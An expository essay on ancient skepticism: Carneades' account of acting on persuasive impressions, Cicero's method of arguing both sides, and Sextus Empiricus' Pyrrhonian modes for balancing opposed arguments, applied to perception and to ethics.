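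In *Living in Doubt*, Obdrzalek (2006) follows Gisela Striker in finding two complaints against the skeptic. One is that he could not move at all. The other is that, even if he could, he would have no standard for choosing one action over another. Arcesilaus had replied that a skeptic can act without assent by following what is reasonable. Carneades gave a much more detailed answer.

Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, explains why Carneades needed an account of how to live without the impressions that the Stoics said could not be false. The two schools had reached a standoff over these impressions. When the Academics raised the example of identical twins, the Stoics answered that families can tell twins apart, just as some farmers know which hen laid an egg. The Stoics then argued that life would be impossible without such impressions. To answer that, Carneades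 only had to describe another way to live, whether or not he believed in it himself.

### The coil of rope

Carneades' alternative was to follow the persuasive impression. Sextus gives the fullest account of this in *Against the Logicians*, part of his *Against the Mathematicians*. According to Sextus, Carneades started with clear impressions that appear true and left out faint ones, such as a glimpse of something tiny or far away. A clear impression is sometimes false, but Carneades thought this too rare to justify distrusting the rest, since people already judge and act by what is usually true.

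A persuasive impression is more trustworthy if no other impression conflicts with it. Someone who thinks he sees Socrates also sees the man's height, his ragged cloak and where he is standing, and if all of these fit, the observer has more reason to think that the man is Socrates. A doctor diagnoses a fever in the same way, from the pulse, temperature, flushing and thirst together.

Sextus' example of a conflict comes from a version of the Helen myth in which Menelaus sails from Troy with a phantom that he takes for his wife. He leaves it on the ship, lands on the island of Pharos and meets the real Helen. His impression of her is true, but he checks it against his other beliefs, as Carneades recommends, and rejects it because he wrongly believes he left Helen on the ship.

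The most trustworthy impressions are those that a person has also tested. A man in an unlit room sees a coil of rope, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. Then he turns back to look. The coil isn't moving, so he begins to doubt that it is a snake, but he remembers that snakes sometimes go stiff in winter. He pokes it with a stick, and only then concludes that it is not a snake. Someone testing an impression thoroughly would also ask whether his eyesight is good, whether the air is clear, and whether he is awake and sane. (In another book Sextus puts testing second and the absence of conflict third. Obdrzalek prefers the order given here, because a person can notice a conflict without trying, while testing takes work.)

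How much to test an impression depends on the stakes and the time available. In a small matter people question one witness, in a larger one several, and in the most serious they check each witness against the others. Carneades' school likewise relied on a merely persuasive impression in trivial matters, asked for an impression that didn't conflict with others in more important matters, and wanted a tested impression for anything that affects happiness.

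This doesn't apply when there is no time to check. A man running from his enemies comes to a ditch and has the impression that they are waiting in it. He turns away without looking, although his life is at stake. This is sensible even if an ambush is unlikely, since a detour may do him little harm and an ambush could kill him. So his turning away doesn't show whether he believes anyone is in the ditch.

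### Clitomachus and Philo

Carneades' successors disagreed about whether someone who follows a persuasive impression also accepts it. The Stoics held that nobody can act without assent and that a wise person assents only to what is certain. If nothing is certain, a wise person can act only if one of these claims is false, and Carneades had argued against each at different times.

Clitomachus held that a wise person never assents, but can act on persuasive impressions and answer yes or no according to how things appear. He praised Carneades for a labor worthy of Hercules, driving assent out of people's minds like a wild beast. Philo of Larissa held that a wise person may assent to what is persuasive, and so hold opinions, provided he recognizes that they could be wrong.

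Suppose one doctor follows Clitomachus and another follows Philo, and both find a patient flushed, hot and thirsty. Both treat him for fever, and if his family asks whether he has one, both say yes. Philo's doctor believes he does but admits he could be mistaken. Clitomachus' doctor is saying how the case looks to him, and would use the word "assent" only for something he could not be wrong about.

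*Radicalism and Moderation in the New Academy* (Allen 2022) argues that the two sides disagreed less about how well people can know things than about what standard people should be held to. Clitomachus kept the Stoic ideal of accepting only what is certain, although he thought nobody had reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carneades suggests why others would not keep it, since there is little point in reserving a special kind of approval for certainty if certainty is neither possible nor needed.

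Clitomachus' view is harder to hold if following an impression means not even thinking it likely. Obdrzalek imagines someone who says that he isn't drinking his coffee because it is too hot, but that he doesn't believe it is hot. The man at the ditch is a partial answer to her, since the possibility of an ambush is a good reason to turn away even if he doesn't believe there is one. But he does seem to believe that enemies are chasing him and would kill him. It is easier to act without accepting one particular claim than without accepting any.

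The evidence for the dispute is thin. In the manuscripts of Cicero's *Academica*, a character named Catulus says that the wise person will hold opinions, and in the next sentence he approves of suspending judgment about everything. The second sentence is ungrammatical and inconsistent with the first, and editors usually correct it so that he does *not* approve. Allen accepts the correction, which makes Catulus a spokesman for a view like Philo's.

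Cicero says he trusts Clitomachus over Philo about what Carneades meant. Allen thinks Cicero consistently held Clitomachus' view himself, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Cicero closer to Philo. Either view would let him prefer one side of an argument after hearing both.

### Cicero's procedure

Cicero relied on persuasive impressions in philosophy as well as in practical decisions. In the *Academica*, a wise man boards a ship for a voyage of about four miles. The crew is good and the weather is calm, so he expects to arrive, though he can't be certain. Cicero takes the same approach to the Academics' own claim that nobody can grasp anything with certainty. Their opponents said that the Academics must at least know this claim to be true. Cicero replies that he finds it persuasive, as he does many things about how people ought to act, but that he has nothing persuasive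 to go on when asked whether the number of stars is odd or even.

Cicero compared philosophical theories by arguing both sides. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he says in the *Tusculan Disputations* that Carneades kept his opinion to himself, tried to free others from error, and looked in every discussion for the most probable answer. Cicero built his dialogues on this method. One speaker presents a school's theory as well as he can, and another attacks it just as hard. Cicero leaves readers to decide which case is more like the truth, so that they go by the arguments and not by his authority. Kotarcic points out that Cicero's ideal orator also has this skill, and can either argue both sides, as Aristotle taught, or argue against whatever anyone proposes, as Arcesilaus and Carneades did.

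In Cicero's *De Natura Deorum* ("On the Nature of the Gods"), Velleius speaks for the Epicureans and Balbus for the Stoics, and Cotta, an Academic, argues against each. Balbus cites the regular movements of the heavens as evidence that the gods govern the world for our benefit. Cotta, a Roman priest, does not deny that there are gods, but he says that Balbus has not proved his case. He argues that if the gods looked after us, good people would do well and criminals would not. Carneades had likewise attacked the Stoics' theology to show that they had established nothing about the gods, not that there were none.

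At the end Cotta says he would be glad to be refuted, and Balbus asks for another day to reply. Cicero, who has been listening, then reports that Velleius thought Cotta's argument truer, while Cicero himself thought Balbus' came closer to a likeness of the truth.

Cicero and Cotta belonged to the same school, so Cicero's verdict is some evidence that he was not just supporting his own side. Velleius' verdict is less impressive because Epicureans denied that the gods govern the world, so he would have rejected Balbus' theory before hearing Cotta. But Cicero gives no reason for his own verdict, and he prefers Balbus' case even though nobody has answered Cotta's objections to it. He may have thought that Balbus could answer them, that the order of the heavens outweighed them, or that a Roman statesman ought not to be seen siding against providence. Readers can't tell which, and they can't fully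 repeat the comparison because part of Cotta's last speech is lost. Cicero is no clearer than Aristotle about how to weigh speeches, though he does explain which ones to listen to.

### Persuasive or well supported

If "persuasive" means only that something convinces people, someone who follows Cicero's procedure may just be choosing the better speaker. Cicero's own definition doesn't rule this out. In *On Invention*, an early work, he says the probable is what usually happens, what people believe, or something that resembles these, and people may believe a claim that has no good evidence behind it.

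Many scholars think that by "persuasive" Carneades meant only "convincing". According to the historian of philosophy Michael Frede, we sometimes look more closely before acting on an impression, but this is a fact about our psychology, and we need not think that looking has made the impression more likely to be true. Obdrzalek replies that a man unsure of what he sees would then have no more reason to check the light than to "dance a jig". She adds that telling someone to follow whatever impression moves him to act would not help him decide what to do. Some scholars object that the Greeks had no concept of probability. Obdrzalek grants that they had no theory of it, but points out that they played dice and that Athenian lenders charged more interest on riskier voyages.

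She is right about the rope. The man pokes it because a live snake would probably move, and that reason has nothing to do with how convinced he feels. But she admits that her reading leaves Carneades with a difficulty, because he says that persuasive impressions are mostly true and can support this only with other persuasive impressions. Lucullus, who argues against the Academics in Cicero's dialogue, makes a related complaint that nobody can recognize what is like the truth without recognizing the truth. Similarly, someone who has never seen Leon can't say whether a portrait looks like him.

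A man who decides that a coil is a rope can test his judgment by picking it up, and if he were repeatedly bitten by snakes, he would learn to check more carefully. This is a practical reply in the case of ropes, but it does not answer someone who suspects that all our impressions are false. Obdrzalek notes, however, that neither the Academics nor the Stoics took that possibility seriously.

### Checking a claim about justice

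A claim about justice, such as that a shipwrecked man may not push a weaker man off a plank, doesn't get this kind of later correction. Several of Carneades' checks have counterparts for the plank claim.

| What to check | The coil of rope | The plank |
|---|---|---|
| The person judging | Is he awake, and can he see well? | Is he calm, and does he stand to gain? |
| The conditions | Is there enough light? | Does he know who had the plank first? |
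| Time | Has he looked for long enough? | Has he thought about it, or only reacted? |
| Other impressions | Do they fit with its being a snake? | Does he judge similar cases in the same way? |
| A further test | He pokes it with a stick | He changes the case and judges again |

The first three checks work about equally well in both cases. A drowning man is badly placed to judge whether he may take the plank, much as a man in the dark is when he has to tell whether something is a snake.

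The fourth is less reliable for questions of justice. A Gaul who thinks farming disgraceful and raiding honorable may find no conflict among his beliefs, because he learned them all from the same people. Menelaus, by contrast, could have tested his beliefs by going back to the ship to look for the phantom.

The two cases differ most in the last check. When the man pokes the coil, whether it moves does not depend on what he thinks about snakes. Someone who changes the plank case, for instance by supposing that both men reached the plank together, makes another moral judgment and may repeat the mistake in the first. He can find out that he has been inconsistent, or that he was relying on a detail he had not noticed, but not that he and everyone he knows are wrong.

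Carneades asked for the most thorough testing in matters that affect happiness. These include questions about how to live, which his tests suit least. He may have seen this. Obdrzalek suggests that Carneades found many sense impressions probable, but had heard too many good counterarguments to think any philosophical position more likely to be true than false. If so, he would have trusted the man with the stick but had doubts about Cicero's verdict on the gods.

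## How Pyrrhonists brought opposing arguments into balance

After hearing a Stoic and an Academic debate the nature of the gods, Cicero could say which case seemed closer to the truth. A Pyrrhonist who leaned toward one case would have looked for more arguments for the other until he no longer leaned either way. Sextus Empiricus explains this method in the first book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* and applies it to the dogmatists' logic, physics and ethics in the other two.

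### Sextus' definition

Sextus defines skepticism as an ability to set up any kind of opposition among things that appear and things that people think. He calls opposed accounts equipollent when neither is more convincing than the other. He says this equality leads the skeptic first to suspend judgment and then to tranquillity.

Sextus opposes appearances, which are mostly perceptions, and thoughts, which are mostly theories, in three ways. He sets one appearance against another with a tower that looks round from far away and square from close up. He sets one thought against another with two people, one of whom infers from the order of the heavens that there is a providence, while the other infers from the troubles of good people that there isn't. He sets a thought against an appearance with Anaxagoras's argument that snow, although it looks white, must be black because it is frozen water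 and water is black.

Someone can have this ability without holding any doctrine. The Greek word for "skeptic" comes from a verb meaning "to investigate" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014). Sextus sorts philosophers by how their investigations turned out. Dogmatists think they have found the truth, Academics say that nobody can find it, and skeptics are still looking.

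### From disturbance to tranquillity

According to Sextus, skepticism began with talented people who were troubled by inconsistencies in how things appeared. Honey, for instance, tastes sweet to most people but bitter to people with jaundice. These first skeptics hoped to find peace by working out which appearances were true, but for each argument they found an opposing one that was just as convincing. Unable to decide, they suspended judgment, and the peace they had wanted came anyway.

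Sextus compares the Pyrrhonists to the painter Apelles, who tried to paint the foam on a horse's mouth. He failed so badly that he gave up, took the sponge he used to clean his brushes, and threw it at the picture. It left a mark that looked just like foam.

Sextus calls suspension a standstill of the intellect. Someone who has never heard of honey hasn't suspended judgment about whether it is sweet, because he has never considered the question.

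The story of Apelles suits a beginner better than an experienced skeptic. Apelles wasn't trying to paint when he threw his sponge, but a painter who has seen the result may throw the next one on purpose. Likewise, a skeptic who has often become calm after suspending judgment has a reason to aim at suspending it, and the first skeptics had no such reason.

Sextus also says that tranquillity follows suspension of judgment as a shadow follows a body, which sounds as if it doesn't come by chance. Machuca (2006), in *The Pyrrhonist's ἀταραξία and φιλανθρωπία* ("The Pyrrhonist's tranquillity and philanthropy"), replies that the Greek verb means "follow closely" and that Sextus is only reporting that the two have gone together so far. Sextus could hardly claim that one causes the other, because he suspends judgment about causes. He also doesn't promise complete peace, since a skeptic still gets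 hungry and thirsty and is free only of the disturbance that comes from opinions.

### The Ten Modes

Skeptics had lists of "modes", or standard ways of producing oppositions, so they did not have to invent each one. The longest list has ten modes, and Sextus attributes it to "older skeptics" in one book and to Aenesidemus in another. It consists mainly of conflicting appearances, sorted by what makes them differ.

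| What differs | An example from Sextus |
|---|---|
| The animal | Perfume is pleasant to people and unbearable to beetles and bees |
| The person | Alexander the Great's steward felt warm in the shade and shivered in the sun |
| The sense | A painting seems to have depth when we look at it but not when we touch it |
| The perceiver's condition | Honey is sweet to most people and bitter to people with jaundice |
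| Position or distance | The tower looks round from far away and square from close up |
| What is mixed in | A body is heavy in air and light in water |
| Quantity | A goat's horn is black, but shavings from it look white |
| What a thing is relative to | Anything appears as it does relative to whoever judges it and what surrounds it |
| How often we meet it | A comet amazes us more than the sun because we rarely see one |
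| Custom, law, myth or theory | Poets show the gods committing adultery, which the law forbids |

Most of these conflicts disappear if we say who is judging and when, as the conflicts in the *Dissoi Logoi* did. Two accounts of honey become opposed only when somebody goes on to say what honey is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Sextus suggests that the modes are meant to produce pairs of arguments like these:

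1. Honey tastes sweet to healthy people, so honey is sweet.
2. Honey tastes bitter to people with jaundice, so honey is bitter.

In an older interpretation by Julia Annas and Jonathan Barnes, the skeptic reasons that he cannot prefer either group's taste and must therefore suspend judgment. The entry objects that "we cannot prefer either" is itself a claim that a skeptic should not assert. It also objects that Sextus describes suspension as something that happens to a person who faces two equal arguments, not as the conclusion of an argument.

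The two arguments about honey have the same form, but that doesn't make them equally strong. "It looks like rain to the forecaster, so it will rain" has the same form as "It looks dry to her three-year-old, so it will stay dry", but nobody would find them equally convincing. We prefer the forecaster's argument because she has usually been right. A dogmatist will likewise prefer the healthy man's taste, but he then has to give the skeptic a reason for preferring it.

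### Agrippa's five modes

Sextus attributes a shorter list to "more recent skeptics", and Diogenes Laertius credits it to Agrippa, who probably lived at the end of the first century BC. The list consists of disagreement, infinite regress, relativity, assumption and circularity. A skeptic could use all five against a dogmatist who claims that honey is sweet by nature.

The skeptic starts with disagreement. Honey tastes bitter to people with jaundice. Sextus reports that Democritus concluded from this that honey is neither sweet nor bitter, while the followers of Heraclitus concluded that it is both. If the dogmatist answers that he has tasted honey himself, the skeptic uses relativity and replies that this shows only how honey tastes to someone in the dogmatist's condition.

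So the dogmatist gives a reason. He is healthy, he says, and healthy people taste things as they are. When the skeptic asks how he knows, he has three options:

- He can give another reason, such as that doctors say so, and then a reason for trusting doctors, and so on. This is a regress, and he never reaches a point from which to begin.
- He can stop and say that healthy people obviously taste things correctly. This is an assumption, and someone else could just as well assume that people with jaundice do.
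- He can say that healthy people must taste things correctly because they find honey sweet, and honey is sweet. This is circular, since he is relying on the claim he set out to prove.

Any chain of reasons a dogmatist gives must go on forever, stop, or return to a reason already in it. Aristotle had considered the same three possibilities and held that a proof can stop at first principles that need no proof.

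It is less clear why any of this should lead to suspension. Barnes thinks Sextus dismisses all three kinds of argument as bad, so anyone with nothing else to go on should suspend judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the counterexample of someone who argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so. Seeing that this is a terrible argument doesn't make anyone undecided about whether the world will end tomorrow. The entry suggests that these modes, too, are ways to produce an opposing argument, for instance by answering one assumption with its opposite.

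Part of the answer may be that Sextus calls arguments equal in "convincingness or lack of convincingness", so two arguments can also balance when neither is convincing. If the skeptic uses the modes equally hard against "honey is sweet" and "honey is bitter", he may leave both without support. The Nostradamus case is different, because most of us have good reasons to expect the world to last until Thursday, and nobody has attacked those reasons.

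But Agrippa's modes do not always leave both sides equally unsupported. Carneades' doctor, who diagnoses a fever from several signs together, has to assume that these signs usually go with fever. Someone who says the patient is well has to assume that all the signs are misleading at once, which is much less likely. A skeptic can use the modes to make the doctor admit that his diagnosis rests on assumptions that can be questioned, but not to show that the two opinions are equally well supported.

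The force of the modes therefore depends on what the dogmatist was claiming. The scholar Gisela Striker takes them to show dogmatists that, by their own standards, they ought to suspend judgment. A Stoic, whose standard is certainty, has a problem if he can't give a reason that needs no further support. Cicero wanted only the view most likely to be true, so he could grant most of what Agrippa said and still prefer one side.

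### Arguments nobody has found yet

Sextus also has a reply for when a skeptic can't think of anything to say against an argument. Before the founder of your school was born, he tells the dogmatist, nobody knew the argument you now find sound, although it was already there to discover. The opposite argument may also exist without being apparent to us, so we should not yet accept yours.

Sometimes this is sensible advice. In Antiphon's javelin case, the dead boy's father thought the defense had no answer, but it turned out to have a good one. A juror who made up his mind after the first speech would have decided too soon. A Greek who heard the arguments for a motionless earth and could not answer them would also have done well to withhold judgment. But the same caution would have kept him from accepting Aristotle's argument that the earth is round, since its shadow on the moon is curved, and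 that argument has held up.

The juror also knows that the defense will speak next, whereas a person with an unanswered argument about honey or the gods knows only that a reply might come. Button (2008), in *Against Pyrrhonian Equipollence*, argues that this possibility is not enough to balance the argument. If I have good reason to think there is a zebra in front of me, equally good reasons to think otherwise may exist. But I don't have them, and the possibility that they exist is not itself an equally good reason. So I still have more reason to believe that the zebra is there.

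Someone may discover an argument against the zebra tomorrow, but someone may also discover another argument for it. Unless we have some indication of which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out and don't change the balance of the known arguments.

Button considers a better version of the reply, which relies on the skeptic's experience. Sextus says that every dogmatic argument he has examined has seemed to him to have an equally convincing counterargument. If this is typical, the next argument probably has one too. Button objects that many people won't have had this experience, and that nobody has found an equally plausible case against the claim that everything is identical to itself. He also objects that the reply applies to itself, because if every argument probably has an equally convincing counterargument, the reply probably has one too.

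A good track record of counterarguments should still lower a person's confidence, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose that philosophers' arguments are right 95 percent of the time when nobody ever finds a good reply and 50 percent of the time when somebody does, and that somebody eventually finds a good reply to 60 percent of them. A philosopher with a new, unanswered argument can't tell which group it belongs to. Of 100 such arguments, 40 will never get a good reply, and 38 of those are right. The other 60 will get one, and 30 of those are right. His conclusion therefore has a 68 percent chance of being right. That is much lower than he would like, but he still has more reason to accept the conclusion than to reject it. The chance falls to 50 percent only if somebody eventually finds a good reply to every argument.

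Sextus says that he has found an equally strong opposing argument for every argument so far, but he was trying to find them and was very good at it. A lawyer who has always found something to say for his clients can't conclude from this that half of them are innocent. To know how often arguments have equals, we would need results from people who were not hoping to find them.

Perhaps Sextus did not mean the undiscovered argument to balance the known one. He says only that we should not accept the dogmatist's case *yet*, and a person can reasonably delay a decision when the evidence favors one side but is incomplete. If so, he has a second way of reaching suspension that doesn't need equal arguments, and his definition mentions only balancing equal arguments.

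### Equally moving or equally good

Button's main distinction is between two senses of "equal". On the psychological reading, two arguments are equal when they happen to move the skeptic equally, so that he cannot choose. On the normative reading, they are equal when they give equally good reason to accept their conclusions, so that he ought not to choose. The first kind of equality can hold without the second. In Button's example, someone's wish for a life after death might balance the arguments against it and leave him undecided, although a wish is no evidence that anyone survives death.

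Sextus often writes in ways that fit the psychological reading. He calls suspension an affection, something that comes over the investigator like a feeling. When he explains the phrase "I suspend judgment", he says that the things in question appear equally convincing to him, but that he does not affirm that they really are.

In other passages, Sextus seems to be telling people what they ought to do, which would be unnecessary if they simply found themselves unable to choose. His reply about undiscovered arguments ends with the advice that we *should not* yet assent. In *Against the Logicians*, he says that when the arguments for and against the dogmatists' theory of signs are equally strong, one *must* suspend judgment and not side unfairly with either party.

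The best evidence for choosing between the readings comes at the end of the *Outlines*, where Sextus asks why skeptics sometimes deliberately use weak arguments. He answers that the skeptic loves humanity and wants to cure dogmatists of their conceit and rashness. Just as a doctor matches the strength of a remedy to the severity of the illness, the skeptic uses weighty arguments on severe cases and weaker ones on people who are easy to cure, because a weak argument is often enough.

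Because Sextus promises elsewhere to examine the dogmatists fairly, Button thinks that even here Sextus's arguments differ in rational strength, and that the dogmatist judges them by his own standards. This would work if the mild cases were people with weak reasons for their beliefs, since a weak argument could match a weak reason in rational strength.

But Sextus matches the strength of the argument to how rash the person is, and a person can be rash or cautious whatever his reasons are. Suppose two students believe in providence because of the same Stoic argument, but one is stubborn and the other changes his mind easily. To give both students equally strong reasons on each side, the skeptic would need to use the same counterargument for both. On Sextus' account, he gives the stubborn student a strong argument and the other a weak one. The second student may then end up undecided even though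 his reasons for believing in providence are still stronger than his reasons against it.

Some scholars have found the passage so strange that they took it for a joke or doubted that Sextus wrote it. Machuca finds nothing in the text to support either suggestion. He also asks why a skeptic who is already calm should care about curing anyone else, and suggests that the skeptic may be following the customs of his community or those of ancient doctors, many of whom connected medicine with philanthropy. Sextus was a doctor. Machuca concludes that a person could be a Pyrrhonist without any interest in curing people, so adjusting the dose may not be essential to the school.

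The psychological reading best fits how Sextus describes himself. He uses "must" and "should" mostly when arguing with dogmatists, whom he holds to their own commitment to follow reasons. On this reading, a patient who feels that two arguments are equal has learned something about how they affect him. But if someone chose the arguments to produce that feeling, it tells the patient very little about which conclusion has better support.

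### Is it a belief that the arguments are equal?

One objection is that a skeptic who says opposing arguments are equal is making a claim like anyone else's. If he believes it, he has a belief, and if he applies it to all arguments, he seems to have a bold theory about what people can establish.

Sextus answers that when he says "To every argument an equal argument is opposed", he means that for every dogmatic argument he has examined, another appears to him equally convincing. He is describing his own experience and leaves open what he may find later. He also accepts that some of his arguments count against themselves, and compares them to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with what they drive out.

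This deals with the contradiction. Someone who says "both wines taste equally good to me" hasn't put forward a theory of wine. On one common view of belief, though, the speaker is still expressing a belief about how things appear, and scholars disagree about how many beliefs Sextus allows. Barnes and Myles Burnyeat think he allows none. Michael Frede thinks a skeptic can have ordinary beliefs as long as he hasn't reached them by weighing arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors this reading. On Frede's view, the skeptic can even believe that nobody has settled these questions, if that is just the impression years of inconclusive debates have left on him.

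However, if Sextus is only reporting how the arguments strike him, other people have no particular reason to suspend judgment too, just as they have no reason to like both wines. Button replies for the skeptic that a dogmatist can't ignore an argument merely because the speaker doesn't believe it. If the argument looks good by the dogmatist's own standards, he has to answer it. That is true, but then his reason to respond comes from the argument itself, and the skeptic's report that it balances another adds nothing.

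### Is the skeptic still inquiring?

Another common objection is that someone who wants two sides to come out equal is no longer looking for the truth. Sextus says skeptics are still investigating. But he also says they study nature to oppose every argument with an equal one, and for the sake of tranquillity.

A skeptic can suspend judgment and keep inquiring, just as a doctor without a diagnosis can order another test. Hoping for peace of mind doesn't rule out inquiry either, since people can look for the truth and want something else from finding it. Among the scholars in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, Casey Perin thinks the skeptic wants both truth and peace of mind. Svavar Svavarsson thinks the skeptic has a different motive but uses methods that aim at the truth, much as a chess player who plays for money still tries to win.

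The chess comparison also shows what is worrying about the skeptic. A player who needs only a draw follows the same rules as one who wants to win, but he chooses different moves. When one side of a question looks stronger, an ordinary inquirer will check both sides again, while a person who wants balance will look only for arguments for the weaker side. Sextus mentions skeptics who use their slogan about equal arguments this way, as an instruction to each other to oppose an equal argument to every dogmatic one, so that no dogmatist will trick them into giving up the investigation and losing their tranquillity.

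If the skeptic can't find an equally strong opposing argument, he can still appeal to one that nobody has discovered yet. A person who does this every time will never accept a conclusion, however good the evidence for it and however long he goes on reading and debating.

Sextus does not have to be that person. He says that some things may turn out to be knowable, and he does not predict how future arguments will strike him. Machuca points out that in a passage of *Against the Mathematicians*, Sextus says that skeptics came to philosophy wanting to reach the truth, and does not mention tranquillity. Machuca also notes that Sextus calls tranquillity the skeptic's aim "up to now", as if a skeptic could give it up. Someone who suspended judgment only when the arguments he knew of seemed equal, and accepted a conclusion when they did not, would be inquiring in good faith, though he might not stay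 a skeptic for long.

The skeptic might not stay calm either. Burnyeat argues that a skeptic can't be at peace unless he is somehow satisfied that no answer is coming, because otherwise the open question will keep bothering him. If Burnyeat is right, a skeptic has less reason to expect tranquillity the more seriously he inquires. But many people live comfortably with questions they would like to answer, so this depends on the person and how much the answer matters to him.

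### Protagoras and the Academics

Sextus knew that his school looked like some others, and he ends the first book of the *Outlines* by explaining the differences. Protagoras also began from the fact that things appear differently to different people. According to Sextus, he concluded that matter is always changing and contains the basis for everything that appears to anyone. The healthy man and the man with jaundice are then both right, because each picks out something that is really in the honey. Sextus objects that this is a theory about things nobody can observe. A Pyrrhonist would agree that honey tastes sweet to one man and bitter to the other, but would not say that either of them is right about the honey. (The theory of changing matter may not have been Protagoras' own, since Plato connects it with him in the *Theaetetus* while admitting that he is filling in what Protagoras did not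 say in public.)

The Academics were closer to the Pyrrhonists, and Sextus treats them separately. He says that Arcesilaus was almost a Pyrrhonist, because he suspended judgment about everything and did not rank one thing as more convincing than another. The difference Sextus suggests is that Arcesilaus treated suspension as good by nature, while a Pyrrhonist would say only that it appears good to him.

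Sextus is more critical of Carneades and Clitomachus. He says they assert that nobody can grasp anything, while a Pyrrhonist thinks somebody might. He adds that both schools speak of being persuaded but mean different things by it. Carneades' followers accept a persuasive impression because they are strongly inclined to, while the skeptic gives way without any strong inclination, as a boy follows his tutor.

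The first complaint is probably unfair, since Cicero found that claim persuasive without claiming to know it. But the schools did differ. Sextus says that anyone who prefers one appearance to another as more convincing takes on the character of a dogmatist. By that standard, Cicero became one when he decided that the Stoic's case about the gods came closer to the truth.

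## Pyrrhonian suspension applied to good and bad

Sextus applies his method to ethics in the third book of the *Outlines* and again in *Against the Ethicists*, where he targets the belief that some things are good or bad by nature, and not only in somebody's opinion. Machuca explains in *Moderate Ethical Realism in Sextus' Against the Ethicists?* that "good" and "bad" here cover anything people think worth pursuing or avoiding, such as pleasure, wealth and death, not just right and wrong.

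### Fire, snow and the good

Sextus, in *Against the Ethicists*, starts from fire, which warms everyone, and snow, which chills everyone. He reasons that whatever is good by nature should affect everyone alike too:

1. If anything is good by nature, it is good for everyone.
2. Nothing is good for everyone.
3. So nothing is good by nature.

Sextus argues the same way about the bad. His main evidence for the second statement is that people disagree. Diogenes Laertius, who reports a short version of the argument, mentions that Epicurus thought pleasure was good and Antisthenes thought it was bad. The *Outlines* adds that pleasures bring pains with them, since the drunkard who enjoys his wine ends up poor and ill. The Stoics ranked wealth above poverty, but if a tyrant were attacking the rich and leaving the poor in peace, everyone would rather be poor. Some people think courage is good by nature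 because lions and bulls are brave, and Sextus replies that deer and hares are naturally timid.

Fire and snow are convenient examples, but many natural effects vary. Hemlock is poisonous by nature, yet Sextus repeats a story about an old woman in Attica who swallowed thirty drams of it unharmed. Aristotle had pointed out that the right hand is stronger by nature, although anyone could become ambidextrous. Sextus even contradicts his own example when he discusses causes, arguing that fire burns some things and not others, and so does not burn by its own nature. In the *Outlines* he claims only that what is natural affects everyone in a "natural condition" alike, but a dogmatist can then say that anyone who sees nothing good in virtue is not in that condition.

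The argument also rests on a confusion between being good for everyone and seeming good to everyone. The quarrel about pleasure shows only that pleasure does not seem good to everyone. Epicurus can reply that it is good for Antisthenes too, and that Antisthenes is mistaken. To block this reply, we would have to change the first statement to "whatever is good by nature *seems* good to everyone." But then nobody could ever be mistaken about what is good, which Epicurus denies.

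The version in Diogenes continues with a better argument. Not everything that somebody thinks good can be good, because the same thing would then be both good and bad. So we have to decide whose opinion is right, and we can't, because the arguments on each side are equally strong. This argument doesn't rely on the examples of fire and snow, though it does rely on that equality. Its conclusion is that nobody knows what is good by nature, rather than that nothing is good by nature, which was the conclusion drawn from fire and snow.

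Even if nothing is good or bad in every situation, an act can still be right in a particular one, as taking a suicidal friend's sword is in the *Dissoi Logoi*. Machuca calls this view moderate ethical realism. Sextus' argument does not count against it, and some passages in *Against the Ethicists* read as if he held it himself.

### Suspension or denial

A skeptic who concludes that nothing is good or bad by nature is doing what dogmatists do, by Sextus' account, which is reaching conclusions. Sextus is careful about this in the *Outlines*, where he attributes the argument to unnamed people, says that the dogmatists are mistaken about things that "perhaps" do not exist, and ends by saying that the skeptic suspends judgment. He is less careful in *Against the Ethicists*. There he presents the claim that nothing is good or bad by nature as the skeptics' own teaching and promises a happy life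 to anyone who accepts it, but he also says that people who suspend judgment have the easiest life.

Richard Bett thinks that Sextus means the denial. On his account, the first part of the book preserves an older Pyrrhonism, going back to Aenesidemus, in which suspending judgment meant only refusing to say what anything is like by nature. Someone who says that pleasure is *not* good by nature has not said what it is like, so he has still suspended judgment in this sense. Machuca objects that in the other four surviving books of the same work, suspending judgment about a thing means neither affirming nor denying that it exists.

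Machuca reads Sextus's denials as one half of a balance. Nearly everyone already believes that some things are good by nature, so Sextus only has to supply arguments against that belief. Machuca also thinks Sextus borrowed the premise about nature from his opponents. The Stoic Aristo, for example, used it against other Stoics, who ranked health above sickness.

Machuca's reading fits the *Outlines* well, though he says it makes *Against the Ethicists* look only somewhat less dogmatic. On this reading, arguments that rest on a borrowed premise have no force against people who reject it, as Aristotle did. A reader who already thinks that nothing is good or bad would need arguments for the opposite view, which Sextus hardly provides.

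### Conflicting customs

Sextus supports his case with a long list of customs. Many resemble those in the *Dissoi Logoi*, but he also sets custom against law, myth and philosophy, and finds conflicts within a single society.

| Subject | What Sextus says "we" think | What he sets against it |
|---|---|---|
| Banditry | It is illegal and unjust | Cilicians honored men who died as bandits |
| Theft | It is illegal and unjust | Spartans, some say, punished thieves only for getting caught |
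| Old parents | The law tells children to look after them | Scythians cut the throats of people over sixty |
| Killing | The law punishes homicide | Crowds praise gladiators who kill |
| Children | Parents protect them | In myth, the god Kronos ate his own |
| Earrings on men | They are shameful | Among Syrians they are a sign of noble birth |

Each row supplies a pair of arguments. In one pair, banditry is bad because we condemn it, and good because the Cilicians admired it. Someone who has only the two customs to go on can't prefer ours merely because it is ours, so he suspends judgment. He can't attribute the difference to ignorance either, because philosophers also disagree. For example, the tyrant Dionysius offered Plato and Aristippus a long Persian robe. Plato said that he could never wear a woman's clothes, but Aristippus took it, saying that a chaste woman stays chaste even at a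 party.

Some of the evidence is poor. Harland (2022), in *Mediterranean peoples*, doubts whether many of these peoples did what Sextus reports, especially the incest, human sacrifice and eating of human flesh. An invented custom can't balance a real one. Other conflicts are less deep than they seem. Egyptians embalm the dead and keep them above ground, while others bury them at once to spare them the sunlight, but both may be trying to respect the dead. Romans were inconsistent in outlawing homicide while applauding gladiators, but they could also have fixed that by giving up the games.

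Sextus has an answer for practices that everyone seems to condemn. If we had never heard of the Egyptians, he says, we would have wrongly claimed that all peoples forbid marriage between brothers and sisters. A people we don't know of may likewise disagree with us about anything else. This repeats his point about undiscovered arguments and has the same weakness.

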